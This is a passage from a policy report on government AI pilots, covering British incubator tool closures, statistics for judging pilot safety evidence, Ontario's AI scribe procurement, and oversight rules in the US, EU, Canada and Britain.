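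Parlex is harder to judge. The department closed it about five months after it reached the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office in November 2025. The incubator has published user numbers but no comparison with an ordinary search of the parliamentary record. Staff can also connect other AI tools to the same record through the public component, and if those tools work as well as Parlex did, closing it did little harm.

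The closure letter's explanation fits Medguard least well. Say reported in *i.AI develops MedGuard tool for pharmacists* that Laura Gilbert, then the incubator's director, had presented Medguard as a response to fears that complications from multiple prescriptions were harming and even killing people. The team then found that limitations in the data made the tool unworkable, and turned the project into a study of AI on real NHS records. The model detected every known prescribing problem in the 277 cases, but it raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It both found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 130 cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about individual patients, not medical knowledge.

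Medguard was never a pilot in the sense used here, because the planned tool was not built. The evidence justified stopping it, since a pharmacist who followed the model's recommendations without checking would often have done the wrong thing. But the team had given up on the tool for lack of data before it had those results, so Medguard is not a clear example of a safety check stopping a project. The team deserves credit for publishing 45 detailed cases showing where and why the model failed, which other developers can learn from.

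Caddy is the pilot most likely to have been stopped needlessly. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, where a supervisor had to review every AI answer before it could be used to help a client. *Caddy*, on the government's knowledge-sharing site, reports that checked answers came back in about four minutes, and that advisers with the tool were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem and twice as likely to feel confident in their advice. That confidence is only useful if the advice was right, and one AI answer in five needed changes, so the supervisors' review was essential.

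By 2026 more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and more than 70 were waiting for it. Caddy searched only approved sources and worked inside the chat software that advisers already had, which a general chatbot would need further work to do. Murray wrote only that newer platforms had superseded "several" of the tools, so Caddy may not have been one of them.

Caddy may not have stopped, though. The incubator's page, as archived in July 2026, still listed it as live, with an ambition to reach all 250 offices in England and Wales. The closure may have been only a change of owner, with DSIT leaving the charity to run the service, or the page may have been out of date. If the offices did lose Caddy, the government stopped a tool with better trial evidence than some that it kept.

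Two of those it kept are Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Murray described them as having the highest public impact. Consult has saved more than £500,000 in tests on 26 consultations, and the incubator says the tool consistently matched human analysts. That is good evidence, but it measures savings in government offices, while Caddy's trial measured help for people with debts and housing problems.

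The promised benefit for legacy systems is also uncertain. Murray wrote that closing the pilots would free expert teams to work on areas such as social housing and education, while the money for the digital foundations of public services would come from renegotiating large technology contracts. So the staff who left the AI tools may not have moved to work on old systems. Some of their skills might be useful there, since the IRS has several AI projects that read legacy code and draft modern replacements, including for a taxpayer database written in a 60-year-old programming language.

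The case for putting legacy systems first is still strong. An old payments computer can block one tool after another, and Murray pointed out that people without a safety net suffer most when such systems fail. But when the department postponed its AI deadlines in May, it also told MPs that assessing its legacy systems was complex, Beyond the Vote reports.

### After the department was broken up

On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The Government Digital Service, which leads on modernising public services, moved to the culture department. Murray also moved there, with responsibility for digital transformation, while a new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet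 Office (Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026)). The Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention the incubator or any of the closed tools.

The plan to move effort from AI pilots to old systems had been one department's decision, and it now involves at least two. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned a week after the announcement that separating AI policy from digital and data policy could make good decisions harder. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government told MPs in September that it had still not settled where a small number of DSIT's former policy areas and corporate functions would go, and that the business department would keep part of the AI brief. The government expected to finish the transfers by the end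 of that month.

The new arrangement could still work, since the Cabinet Office has more influence over other departments than DSIT had. But a benefits manager who wants help with the claims tool may now have to ask the Cabinet Office about the AI and the culture department about the old payments computer.

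## What a pilot can and cannot detect

If the department gets a contract, a live link to the payments computer and a manager who is responsible for the results, the board must still decide whether the claims tool is safe enough for every office. The board's evidence comes from a few thousand claims in three offices. Some harms are too rare to show up in a trial of that size, and others would not show up in a trial of any size.

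### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose that staff in the pilot made 500 decisions to cut or stop a payment after the tool picked a claim, and none of those decisions took money from somebody entitled to it. A manager who reported that the tool is safe could still be wrong, because a tool that leads to such errors only occasionally will often lead to none in 500 decisions.

Let *p* be the true rate of these serious errors. If the decisions are independent, the chance of *n* correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

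(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples larger than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications.

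If a pilot makes 500 decisions with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, a national service making 200,000 such decisions a year could wrongly take money from up to 1,200 people.

| Decisions with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | People affected a year, at 200,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
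| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, points out that labelling side effects by this rule can make an effect never seen in the trials look more common than it is. But a pilot that finds no harm is only weak evidence against rates well below the limit. If the true rate were 0.2%, the tool would harm 400 people a year, and a pilot of 500 decisions would still have a 37% chance of finding none.

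A department that wants more certainty can use a higher confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for calculating the limit when there are zero events. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*, which is 0.92% for 500 decisions, or about 1,840 people a year. If the pilot finds one serious error in 500 decisions, the 95% limit rises to about 0.95%, or 1,900 people a year.

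The limit is looser still for small groups. If 50 of the 500 decisions concerned people who needed an interpreter, and all 50 were correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 6%. Nationally, the group would account for 20,000 decisions a year, of which up to 1,200 could be wrong. All 1,200 wrongly treated people could therefore be people who needed an interpreter, and the pilot would not have shown it.

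The calculation also slightly overstates the strength of the pilot's evidence, because errors in one office often share a cause, such as a faulty data feed. A run of 500 correct decisions in three offices is weaker evidence than the same run spread across the whole country.

### Comparing two groups

The board also needs to know whether the tool treats some people worse than others, as the DWP's model for benefit advances did when it referred too many older claimants. Suppose that, among people whose claims are correct, the tool picks 5% of younger claimants and 8% of older ones. In a small trial, chance alone often produces a gap that large.

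Planners therefore choose two figures in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of finding a real gap of a given size. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 5% and 8%, the top line is 7.84 × 0.1211, or about 0.949, and the bottom line is 0.03², or 0.0009. The result is about 1,055 people in each group, and a slightly more exact method gives about 1,060.

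Because the formula squares the gap, small differences take far more people to detect. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435 people in each group, while telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,160. With only 250 in each group, a pilot would detect a gap between 5% and 8% about 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, a minister could truthfully tell parliament that the pilot found no significant difference.

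The claims pilot is better placed than most because reviewers checked 3,000 claims drawn at random. About 2,760 were correct, and the team can run the tool on them to see how many it would have picked. But if older people make up 15% of claimants, only about 414 of the correct claims are theirs. That is too few, even though the larger comparison group reduces the number of older claimants needed from 1,060 to roughly 600 to 700.

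Analysts can also find gaps that do not exist. If they compare ten pairs of groups at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A sponsor can then dismiss an unwelcome result as a fluke, perhaps rightly. Naming the most important comparisons before the trial makes that argument harder to use.

### What a larger sample does not fix

These calculations assume that somebody notices every error. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If staff notice only half of the serious errors, 500 apparently clean decisions provide only as much evidence as 250 would if staff noticed every error, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, or 2,400 people a year. If the department relies on complaints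 and only one wronged claimant in five complains, the limit is 3%, or 6,000 people.

Harm that takes time to appear is also harder to detect. A claimant who wrongly loses a payment may need four months to appeal and win. If the board meets on the last day of a six-month pilot, only the decisions from the first two months have had time to show harm. That is about 167 of the 500, which puts the limit at 1.8%, or 3,600 people a year. The board could use all 500 decisions if it met four months later, but by then the pilot team may have moved on.

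Some harms depend on scale and would not appear in a pilot however long the board waited. Three offices might send a tribunal 60 extra appeals, which it could absorb. A national rollout might produce 20,000, and everyone would then wait longer for a hearing, including people whose claims the tool had never scored.

Counting errors also requires knowing the right answer. Reviewers check the claims that the tool picks, so they find out when it picked one wrongly. Normally nobody checks the claims it passes over, which is why the random half of the pilot is valuable. Other services may have no right answer on file. If an adviser who uses a chatbot tells a woman that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may go home and never learn that the adviser was wrong. Reviewers can also lean towards agreeing with the tool when they can see its score, so some reviewers should judge claims without seeing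 it.

The people in a trial are often unusual too, because offices that volunteer tend to have a manager who likes the idea and staff with time to learn the tool. Their results are useful for showing what the tool can do in willing offices, but the department will later impose it on offices that did not ask for it. Choosing the trial offices at random would give a more accurate forecast, though some of the chosen managers would object.

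Extra supervision has a larger effect. In the Caddy pilot, supervisors reviewed every AI answer. This protected Citizens Advice's clients, but it meant that the number of bad answers reaching them depended on the supervisors as well as the software. Suppose 4% of a tool's answers are seriously wrong and supervisors catch nine in ten of those, so that 0.4% of clients get a wrong answer. If supervisors in full service check only one answer in ten, about 3.6% of clients do, nine times as many with the same software. A pilot team can prepare for this by recording every answer that a supervisor corrects, which shows how the tool would perform alone.

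The supplier may also update its model after the trial, which makes the pilot's results out of date. Repeating the pilot after each update would be impractical. It takes less work to store 1,000 pilot claims whose correct answers the reviewers have settled, and to run each new version on them. If the old and new versions disagree on 40 claims, reviewers need to look only at those 40. The stored claims will gradually stop resembling new ones, so staff also have to keep checking fresh claims.

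### What governments measure

Few governments seem to collect evidence of this kind. In a joint audit that twelve audit offices published in March 2026, EUROSAI asked whether each government had ways to monitor and evaluate the effects of its AI projects. About 44% did and 56% did not. Those percentages match a split of four to five among nine governments, so one different answer would have reversed the majority.

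Only six governments answered the question about which indicators they use. Five named productivity, workload or the efficient use of resources, three named how much people use the tool, two named accuracy (error rates and wrongful flags), and one named security. The question was open-ended and the auditors sorted the answers into categories, so a government that measures accuracy but did not mention it would count as not measuring it.

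The answers are limited, but it makes sense that productivity comes before accuracy. An office can usually get productivity figures from records it already keeps, while measuring accuracy requires somebody to establish the right answer. That order is a problem for safety. If reviewers with the claims tool finish 30% more cases a day, they may be wasting less time on sound claims or spending less time listening to claimants, and the productivity figure would be the same either way.

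Seven of nine governments told EUROSAI that AI had raised productivity. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported gains without a way to assess their projects' effects. They may have relied on supplier figures, staff opinion or a few well-run trials. The auditors also asked how often governments evaluate AI projects and by what percentage productivity had risen, but their chapter on government projects gives no figures for either.

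Six of the seven governments that described their main security risks named data leakage and unauthorised access, but only one government listed security among its indicators. Only 22% of governments, apparently two out of nine, also require developers to audit a system for bias before deployment.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) includes survey answers from 36 countries. Ten of them (28%) had studied the impact of an AI use case, before or after it went into service, though the country table shows only nine. Countries also answered questions about impact across a sector, across the whole government and on society. In the country table, 16 of the 36 had measured none of these. The table lists Britain as having studied impact across government but not the impact of any specific use, so countries may have classified similar work differently.

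Half of the 36 countries said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings. The OECD questions how robust that evidence is, since barely more than a quarter had studied a use case. Fourteen countries (39%) require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 (31%) audit systems afterwards, when a decline in performance would show. The answers leave out Germany and the United States, and they cover 2023 and 2024, so they miss any evaluations begun since then.

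The OECD also says that weak measurement contributes to the spread of pilots with little chance of scaling. This is plausible, but the survey does not test it, because it did not count how many pilots stalled in countries that measure impact and in those that do not.

### Two recordings and twenty points

Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows how a government can test accuracy and learn little from the result. Supply Ontario first asked bidders to declare that their systems met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where evaluators scored them on 51 requirements worth 530 points. One of the 51 was the accuracy of the notes on the two simulated consultations. The report of the Auditor General of Ontario gives the available points and the average score of the 20 suppliers that the agency approved:

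| What evaluators scored | Points available | Average of approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Format and features of the notes | 47 | 43 |
| Security and privacy assessments, outside audit reports | 30 | 10 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
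| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and presence in Ontario for 30%. The approved suppliers did best on note format and on accepting the contract, earning around 90% of the points for each. They earned 60% of the points for accuracy and a third of the points for assessments and outside audits.

Two recordings could not have shown that any system was safe. The rule of three does not work for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1 − √0.05, or 78%, so a system that produced two perfect notes might still make serious mistakes in most consultations. A small test can reveal common errors, though. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded the wrong drug. If the typical rate of wrong drugs had been 1% per consultation, fewer than one of the 20 systems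 would normally have made that mistake in two recordings.

That doesn't mean 60% of real notes would name the wrong drug, because all the suppliers heard the same recordings and one unclear drug name could account for most of the 12 mistakes. Supply Ontario could have settled this with more recordings, covering different drugs and patients with different accents. It asked suppliers to describe their controls for bias but not to provide test results.

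Besides minimum scores, the auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy. Supply Ontario accepted the minimums, which were the more useful half of the advice, and rejected the extra weight. A bidder could lose 159 points and still pass, so a zero for accuracy would have ruled a bidder out only if accuracy had been worth more than 159 points, about eight times its actual weight. A minimum score for accuracy would rule that bidder out directly. However, the agency replied that the minimums will emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy.

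The same audit covers a service that will check people's identities online by matching their faces. In one of its own reports, the supplier described its test group of 214 people as "too small" and not representative enough of Canada's population. Even if the system had wrongly rejected none of the 214, the true rate of wrongful rejection could have been 1.4%, or 14,000 people in every million. For a group that made up a tenth of the sample, the rate could have been about 13%. Another test of the system's defences against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

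The ministry had not challenged these reports or planned better tests when the auditors finished their fieldwork. It has since said that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with diverse users and letting people prove their identity in person instead. The auditors have not yet checked these claims. If the ministry has done as it says, people the system wrongly rejects will at least have another way to use the service.

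### What to settle before the trial starts

If officials wait until after the trial to decide what counts as a bad result, they will be under pressure from a sponsor who wants to continue and a supplier with a contract at stake. The department can reduce that pressure, and make the trial a real safety gate, by writing down the criteria before the trial starts.

The plan for the claims tool should first define a serious error, such as cutting the payment of someone entitled to it. It should then state who will recheck decisions, how long the department will wait for appeals, which groups will be compared, and how many people are needed in each. The offices should use the tool with the same amount of supervision as in full service, or record every correction a supervisor makes. The supplier should agree not to change the model during the trial.

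Then the department needs a limit. This is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and statistics cannot supply it. One sensible reference point is the error rate of staff who work without the tool, because a limit far below that rate could block a tool that would make the service safer. Suppose the department sets the limit at 0.1%, or 200 people a year. It could demand 3,000 decisions without a single serious error, or allow a few errors in a larger trial. The table shows how each rule would treat a good tool with a true rate of 0.02%, which would harm 40 people a year:

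| Serious errors allowed | Decisions needed | Chance of stopping the good tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 45% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 25% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 13% |

Under all three rules, a tool with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing. The first rule, zero tolerance in a trial of 3,000 decisions, is therefore no stricter on a dangerous tool than the others, but it has a 45% chance of needlessly stopping the good one. The largest trial cuts that chance to 13%. If each check costs £50, the largest trial costs £165,000 more than the smallest, which is a modest price for the lower risk.

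The department has to choose one row and keep to it. Suppose officials start with the first rule and, if they find an error, extend the trial to 4,750 decisions and then to 6,300 to try to pass the tool under a later rule. A tool with an error rate exactly at the limit would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Each extension would look reasonable, since more evidence is normally better. Statisticians can design trials that allow for extensions, but they have to build them in from the start.

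The plan should also say when to end the trial early. If it allows two serious errors, the tool has failed at the third, and staff can switch it off that day. A very bad tool, with an error rate of 1%, would make its third error after about 300 decisions on average. If the trial stopped then, about three people would have lost money they were entitled to, compared with about 63 if it ran to the end. This works only if staff recheck decisions within days, because appeals would reveal the errors months too late.

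An affordable pilot cannot rule out very rare harms. The department would need 30,000 decisions without a serious error to bring the limit down to 0.01%, or 20 people a year, and most pilots could not produce that many. It could keep counting as it expands the tool from three offices to 30 and then to the whole country, with the same definition of a serious error and the same power to switch the tool off. The evidence would grow with the number of people at risk, but the department would have to keep paying reviewers to recheck decisions after the pilot budget had ended.

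## Which rules apply during a pilot and who can stop it

A department that writes down an error limit before a trial can drop it afterwards, unless somebody outside the project can hold it to the limit. Several governments have rules that could do this. Officials must check certain AI systems for harm, and in some cases must switch them off. The rules differ on whether they cover a trial as small as the claims tool's six months in three offices:

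| Rules | What triggers them | Do they cover a pilot on real claims? | Who can make an exception | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: memo M-25-21 | The AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Mostly not, if the pilot meets four conditions | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency itself |
| EU: AI Act | The use is on a list of high-risk purposes | Yes, under separate rules for real-world tests | A national regulator, for a limited time in urgent cases | A national regulator |
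| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The system makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision about a client | Probably, though test environments are exempt | The Treasury Board, which issued the directive | The department's top official or the Treasury Board, by refusing approval |
| Britain: transparency standard and service assessments | The tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or deals with the public directly | Yes, but the main duty is to publish a description | Departments, on set grounds such as national security | Officials who approve spending, and service assessors |

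### The American memo

OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025, on the same day as its purchasing memo, M-25-22. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. M-25-21 is an instruction within the executive branch, not a law, so agencies answer for breaches mainly to OMB.

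The strict rules apply only to high-impact AI. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including AI used to decide whether somebody stays eligible for a benefit or to detect fraud in government services. The claims tool would fall under both. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. OMB applies the label with or without human oversight, so having a person make the final decision does not exempt a tool. A manager could still reasonably argue that the score is not a "principal basis" for cutting a payment, since reviewers examine each claim themselves. That argument is much less convincing for the decision about whom to investigate, which the score largely determines.

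Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the staff who use the system, provide human oversight, offer people a human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment is the closest of these to a safety gate. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the responsible official must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer can only comment, so the official can sign despite a strongly negative review and still comply.

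If a high-impact use does not meet the seven practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB gave agencies a year to comply, until April 3, 2026.

Agencies can be exempted from the practices in two ways. The first is a waiver, which a chief AI officer may grant for a particular system after concluding, from a written risk assessment, that following a practice would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to recertify the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB also requires an agency to publish how many practices it has waived, even when it keeps the system itself out of its public list.

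The second way is to be a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the seven practices on four conditions:

- the pilot is of limited scale and duration;
- the chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certificate centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency applies the seven practices "where practicable".

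OMB sets no numerical limit on the size or length of a "limited" pilot. Three offices for six months would clearly qualify, but a third of the country for three years might too if the chief AI officer agreed. The certificate is also easier to obtain and keep than a waiver, because the memo does not require a written risk assessment, yearly renewal or public summary for it. A manager whose tool cannot meet the practices therefore has a reason to keep calling it a pilot.

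Agencies add their own procedures. In the AI chapter of its staff manual, issued in February, the IRS (2026) presumes that AI is high-impact if it influences which taxpayers face an audit. Only the Treasury Department's chief AI officer can grant the IRS a waiver, but an IRS data board makes the final decision on exempting a pilot, after a panel of experts reviews the request.

The manual's rules for stopping a system are weaker. When a high-impact system performs badly, the "accountable agency official" must plan to suspend it until it complies. That official is normally the manager who is responsible for the system's results and who accepted its risks. Research on failing projects gives some support to having a different person decide whether to continue.

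### What agencies did at the April deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3 and compared their answers with their public inventories.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported compliance | Veterans Affairs answered all nine compliance questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Stopped or moved back | Veterans Affairs retired four other high-impact uses or returned them to pre-deployment; the State Department retired a high-impact pilot; the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
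| Changed the label | The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact; the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system |
| Waived a practice | The Energy Department waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned |
| Left work unfinished | NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use; the State Department gave no information on appeals for its two |
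| Posted no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs took 4 of 94 high-impact systems out of full use, and the rule is the obvious explanation. But FedScoop gives no reasons for the individual cases, so it is unclear whether the four were harmful, unpopular or only lacked paperwork. The State Department's pilot is even less clear, because the department could have claimed the exemption and continued it.

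An agency may have a legitimate reason to reclassify a system. A general writing assistant is rarely the basis for decisions about people's rights, so the Energy Department may well have corrected a mistake. But reclassifying a system removes all seven duties at once, and outsiders see only the new label and a short justification, if the agency publishes one.

The agencies that posted nothing include some with the most sensitive systems. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and check the face against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year, and the previous administration had begun asking agencies for similar practices in March 2024. It did not update its list until July, when it retired Hurricane Score. OMB had the power to ask any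 agency for proof of compliance, but FedScoop does not report that OMB ordered any agency to switch a system off.

### A European test with an end date

Regulators outside the department enforce the European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to decide whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The claims tool would probably count as high-risk.

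Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that happens before a system goes on the market or into service, so the Act would not apply to the proof of concept on 10,000 fictitious claims. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Act would apply to the pilot in three offices.

The department can run such a pilot lawfully either by meeting every high-risk requirement before the first real claim or by running it as a registered test under Article 60. For a test, the developer, which could be the department itself, sends a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test can last six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the regulator and explaining why. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the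 system's recommendations. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. The regulator can also suspend or end the test on its own authority.

People in the test must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. That works for a chatbot but is close to impossible for a fraud model, because the claimants who lie would be the first to refuse. The Act allows some tests without consent, but only in law enforcement, which may not include a benefits department. The department could still have the tool score claims without anybody acting on the scores, and compare its choices with what reviewers find. It would learn how accurate the tool is but not how staff behave when they use it.

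These rules have little force yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties begin, a department that skips the test and puts the claims tool straight into every office breaks none of them, although data protection law still applies. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in service comply. Departments therefore have some reason to launch early.

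### Canada and Britain

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, applies to systems that replace or assist the judgment of officials who make administrative decisions about the public. This is broader than the American test, because a tool can assist a decision without being a principal basis for it. A tool whose score sends a claim to a reviewer would very likely be covered.

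The directive covers systems in production and excludes those in test environments, so whether it applies to a pilot depends on what "production" means. By this report's definition, the claims pilot is not in production, but a claimant whose payment stops because of it has received a real administrative decision. The sensible reading is that the directive covers trials on real cases and excludes only tests whose results reach nobody, though a department in a hurry might treat both as exempt.

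Before a system goes into production, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. At level three, a person must make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's top official, must approve the system. At level four, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. The government advises departments to fill in the questionnaire at the design stage and again before production, so a team that follows the advice knows its level before the pilot starts.

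Britain has no comparable AI law. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. Tools in a pilot can have records too. Murray (2026) said in *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament in February, that the standard is mandatory for departments by policy, not by law. The government enforces it through spending controls, so a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for such a tool.

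This gives the officials who control the money real but limited power. A promise is enough to release the funds. A pilot that uses a supplier's free trial needs no funds, so officials may have nothing to withhold. A record describes a tool, but completing one doesn't require anyone to show that the tool's risks are acceptable. Murray also said that no single reporting mechanism counts all the AI tools in live use, so the government cannot easily check which records are missing.

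In Britain, assessors check digital services for the public against a 14-point Service Standard at the end of the prototype stage, before a trial service opens to everybody, and before the service becomes permanent. A team that falls short has to fix the problems before it moves on. These checks are in the right places, at both ends of the pilot. But the 14 points cover matters such as understanding users, protecting privacy and running a reliable service, and none deals directly with whether an automated decision is correct. A claims tool that only staff see would probably be assessed inside the department, if at all.

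### When the gate stands at the exit

Under the American exemption, an agency can run the claims tool on real people first, and must show test results, an independent review and a signature only when it wants to use the tool everywhere. This order is reasonable if the pilot ends properly, but if the pilot stalls, the agency never has to meet those requirements.

Stalling may well be common, since more than a third of the federal AI pilots from 2024 were still pilots a year later. The public inventory does not show how many of those were high-impact and overdue, and agencies do not have to publish the chief AI officer's certificate.

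Suppose the claims pilot leads to 500 decisions every six months to cut or stop a payment, and 0.6% of them are wrong. Three people lose money unfairly in the planned six months. If the pilot lasts three years instead, 18 people do, and the tool has made 3,000 decisions. If all 3,000 were correct, they would be enough evidence to meet a limit of one error in a thousand. The department would have gathered the evidence the gate needs, at claimants' expense, but nobody would have a duty to look at it.

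An American pilot continues until somebody ends it, whereas permission for a European test expires after a year at most. The drawback of the European limit is that it can also stop a good tool. If the purchase took two years, a department that started buying the claims tool only after a successful test would have to switch it off and go without it for a year or more, unless it met the full requirements in the meantime.

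The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) found that agencies and suppliers struggle to work out when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. A team could put off the assessments during the pilot because the pilot is exempt, and again during the purchase because the final product is not settled.

### Two watchdog reports

The IRS is a useful example because it has clear written rules. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the agency, reported on its high-impact AI. The inspectors reviewed data quality testing for five uses and found documentation for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Officials said they had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting or standardising them.

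The checks may have happened, and five uses are too few to give a rate for the whole agency. But without test documents, an independent reviewer and the official who signs to accept the risk can only take the team's word that the checks were done. Without those documents, the next team also has no earlier results to compare against when it retrains a model on new data.

The IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of its AI in some cases, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The agency agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. Under the memo, an agency should complete the assessment before deployment and discontinue any use that does not comply. Neither rule seems to have stopped these systems. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, because 65 of the agency's 126 active uses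 in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt as research, according to GAO.

The Pentagon has a different weakness. Much of its AI belongs to national security systems, which M-25-21 excludes, so the department relies on its own approach, Responsible AI. It consists of ethical principles and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. A central office writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. A Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to connect them.

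GAO published its review of this arrangement on October 14, 2026. According to the review, as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council still has no charter that sets out who does what.

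The office behind it had filled three of its ten authorised posts for Responsible AI by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 AI uses at about the same time, according to GAO, or 126 for each filled post. In January the department had adopted a strategy that puts speed first.

The missed meetings probably did not let a particular dangerous system through, because the council discusses problems but does not approve or reject systems. Its absence matters because the separate parts of the department make those decisions, and their practice varies widely. GAO asked ten of them about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets,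 and that three were unsure whether anybody would monitor its output continuously. Ten chosen cases are weak evidence about the other 368, but people who do not know whether a system has monitoring are unlikely to stop it.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to define the council's roles and how often it meets, and to address the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

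### Whether small trials should be exempt

There is a good case for the exemption because some of the seven practices need evidence that only a pilot can supply. An agency is supposed to predict real-world outcomes in its tests and support the expected benefits with specific measures or analysis. It cannot do either well for the claims tool until reviewers have used it. If all the duties applied from the first day, officials would have to submit guesses as evidence.

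The paperwork is also a bigger burden for small projects. Suppose full compliance costs £80,000 per system. That would add 16% to the cost of a £500,000 pilot, but a £50,000 trial would probably never start. If a department pilots ten tools and keeps two, doing the work before every pilot costs £800,000, while doing it only at the exit costs £160,000. Heavy rules can also stop projects needlessly, even when they don't forbid them. In Estonia, organisations abandoned AI projects partly because they were unsure what data protection law allowed. Heavy rules can also push staff towards unchecked tools.

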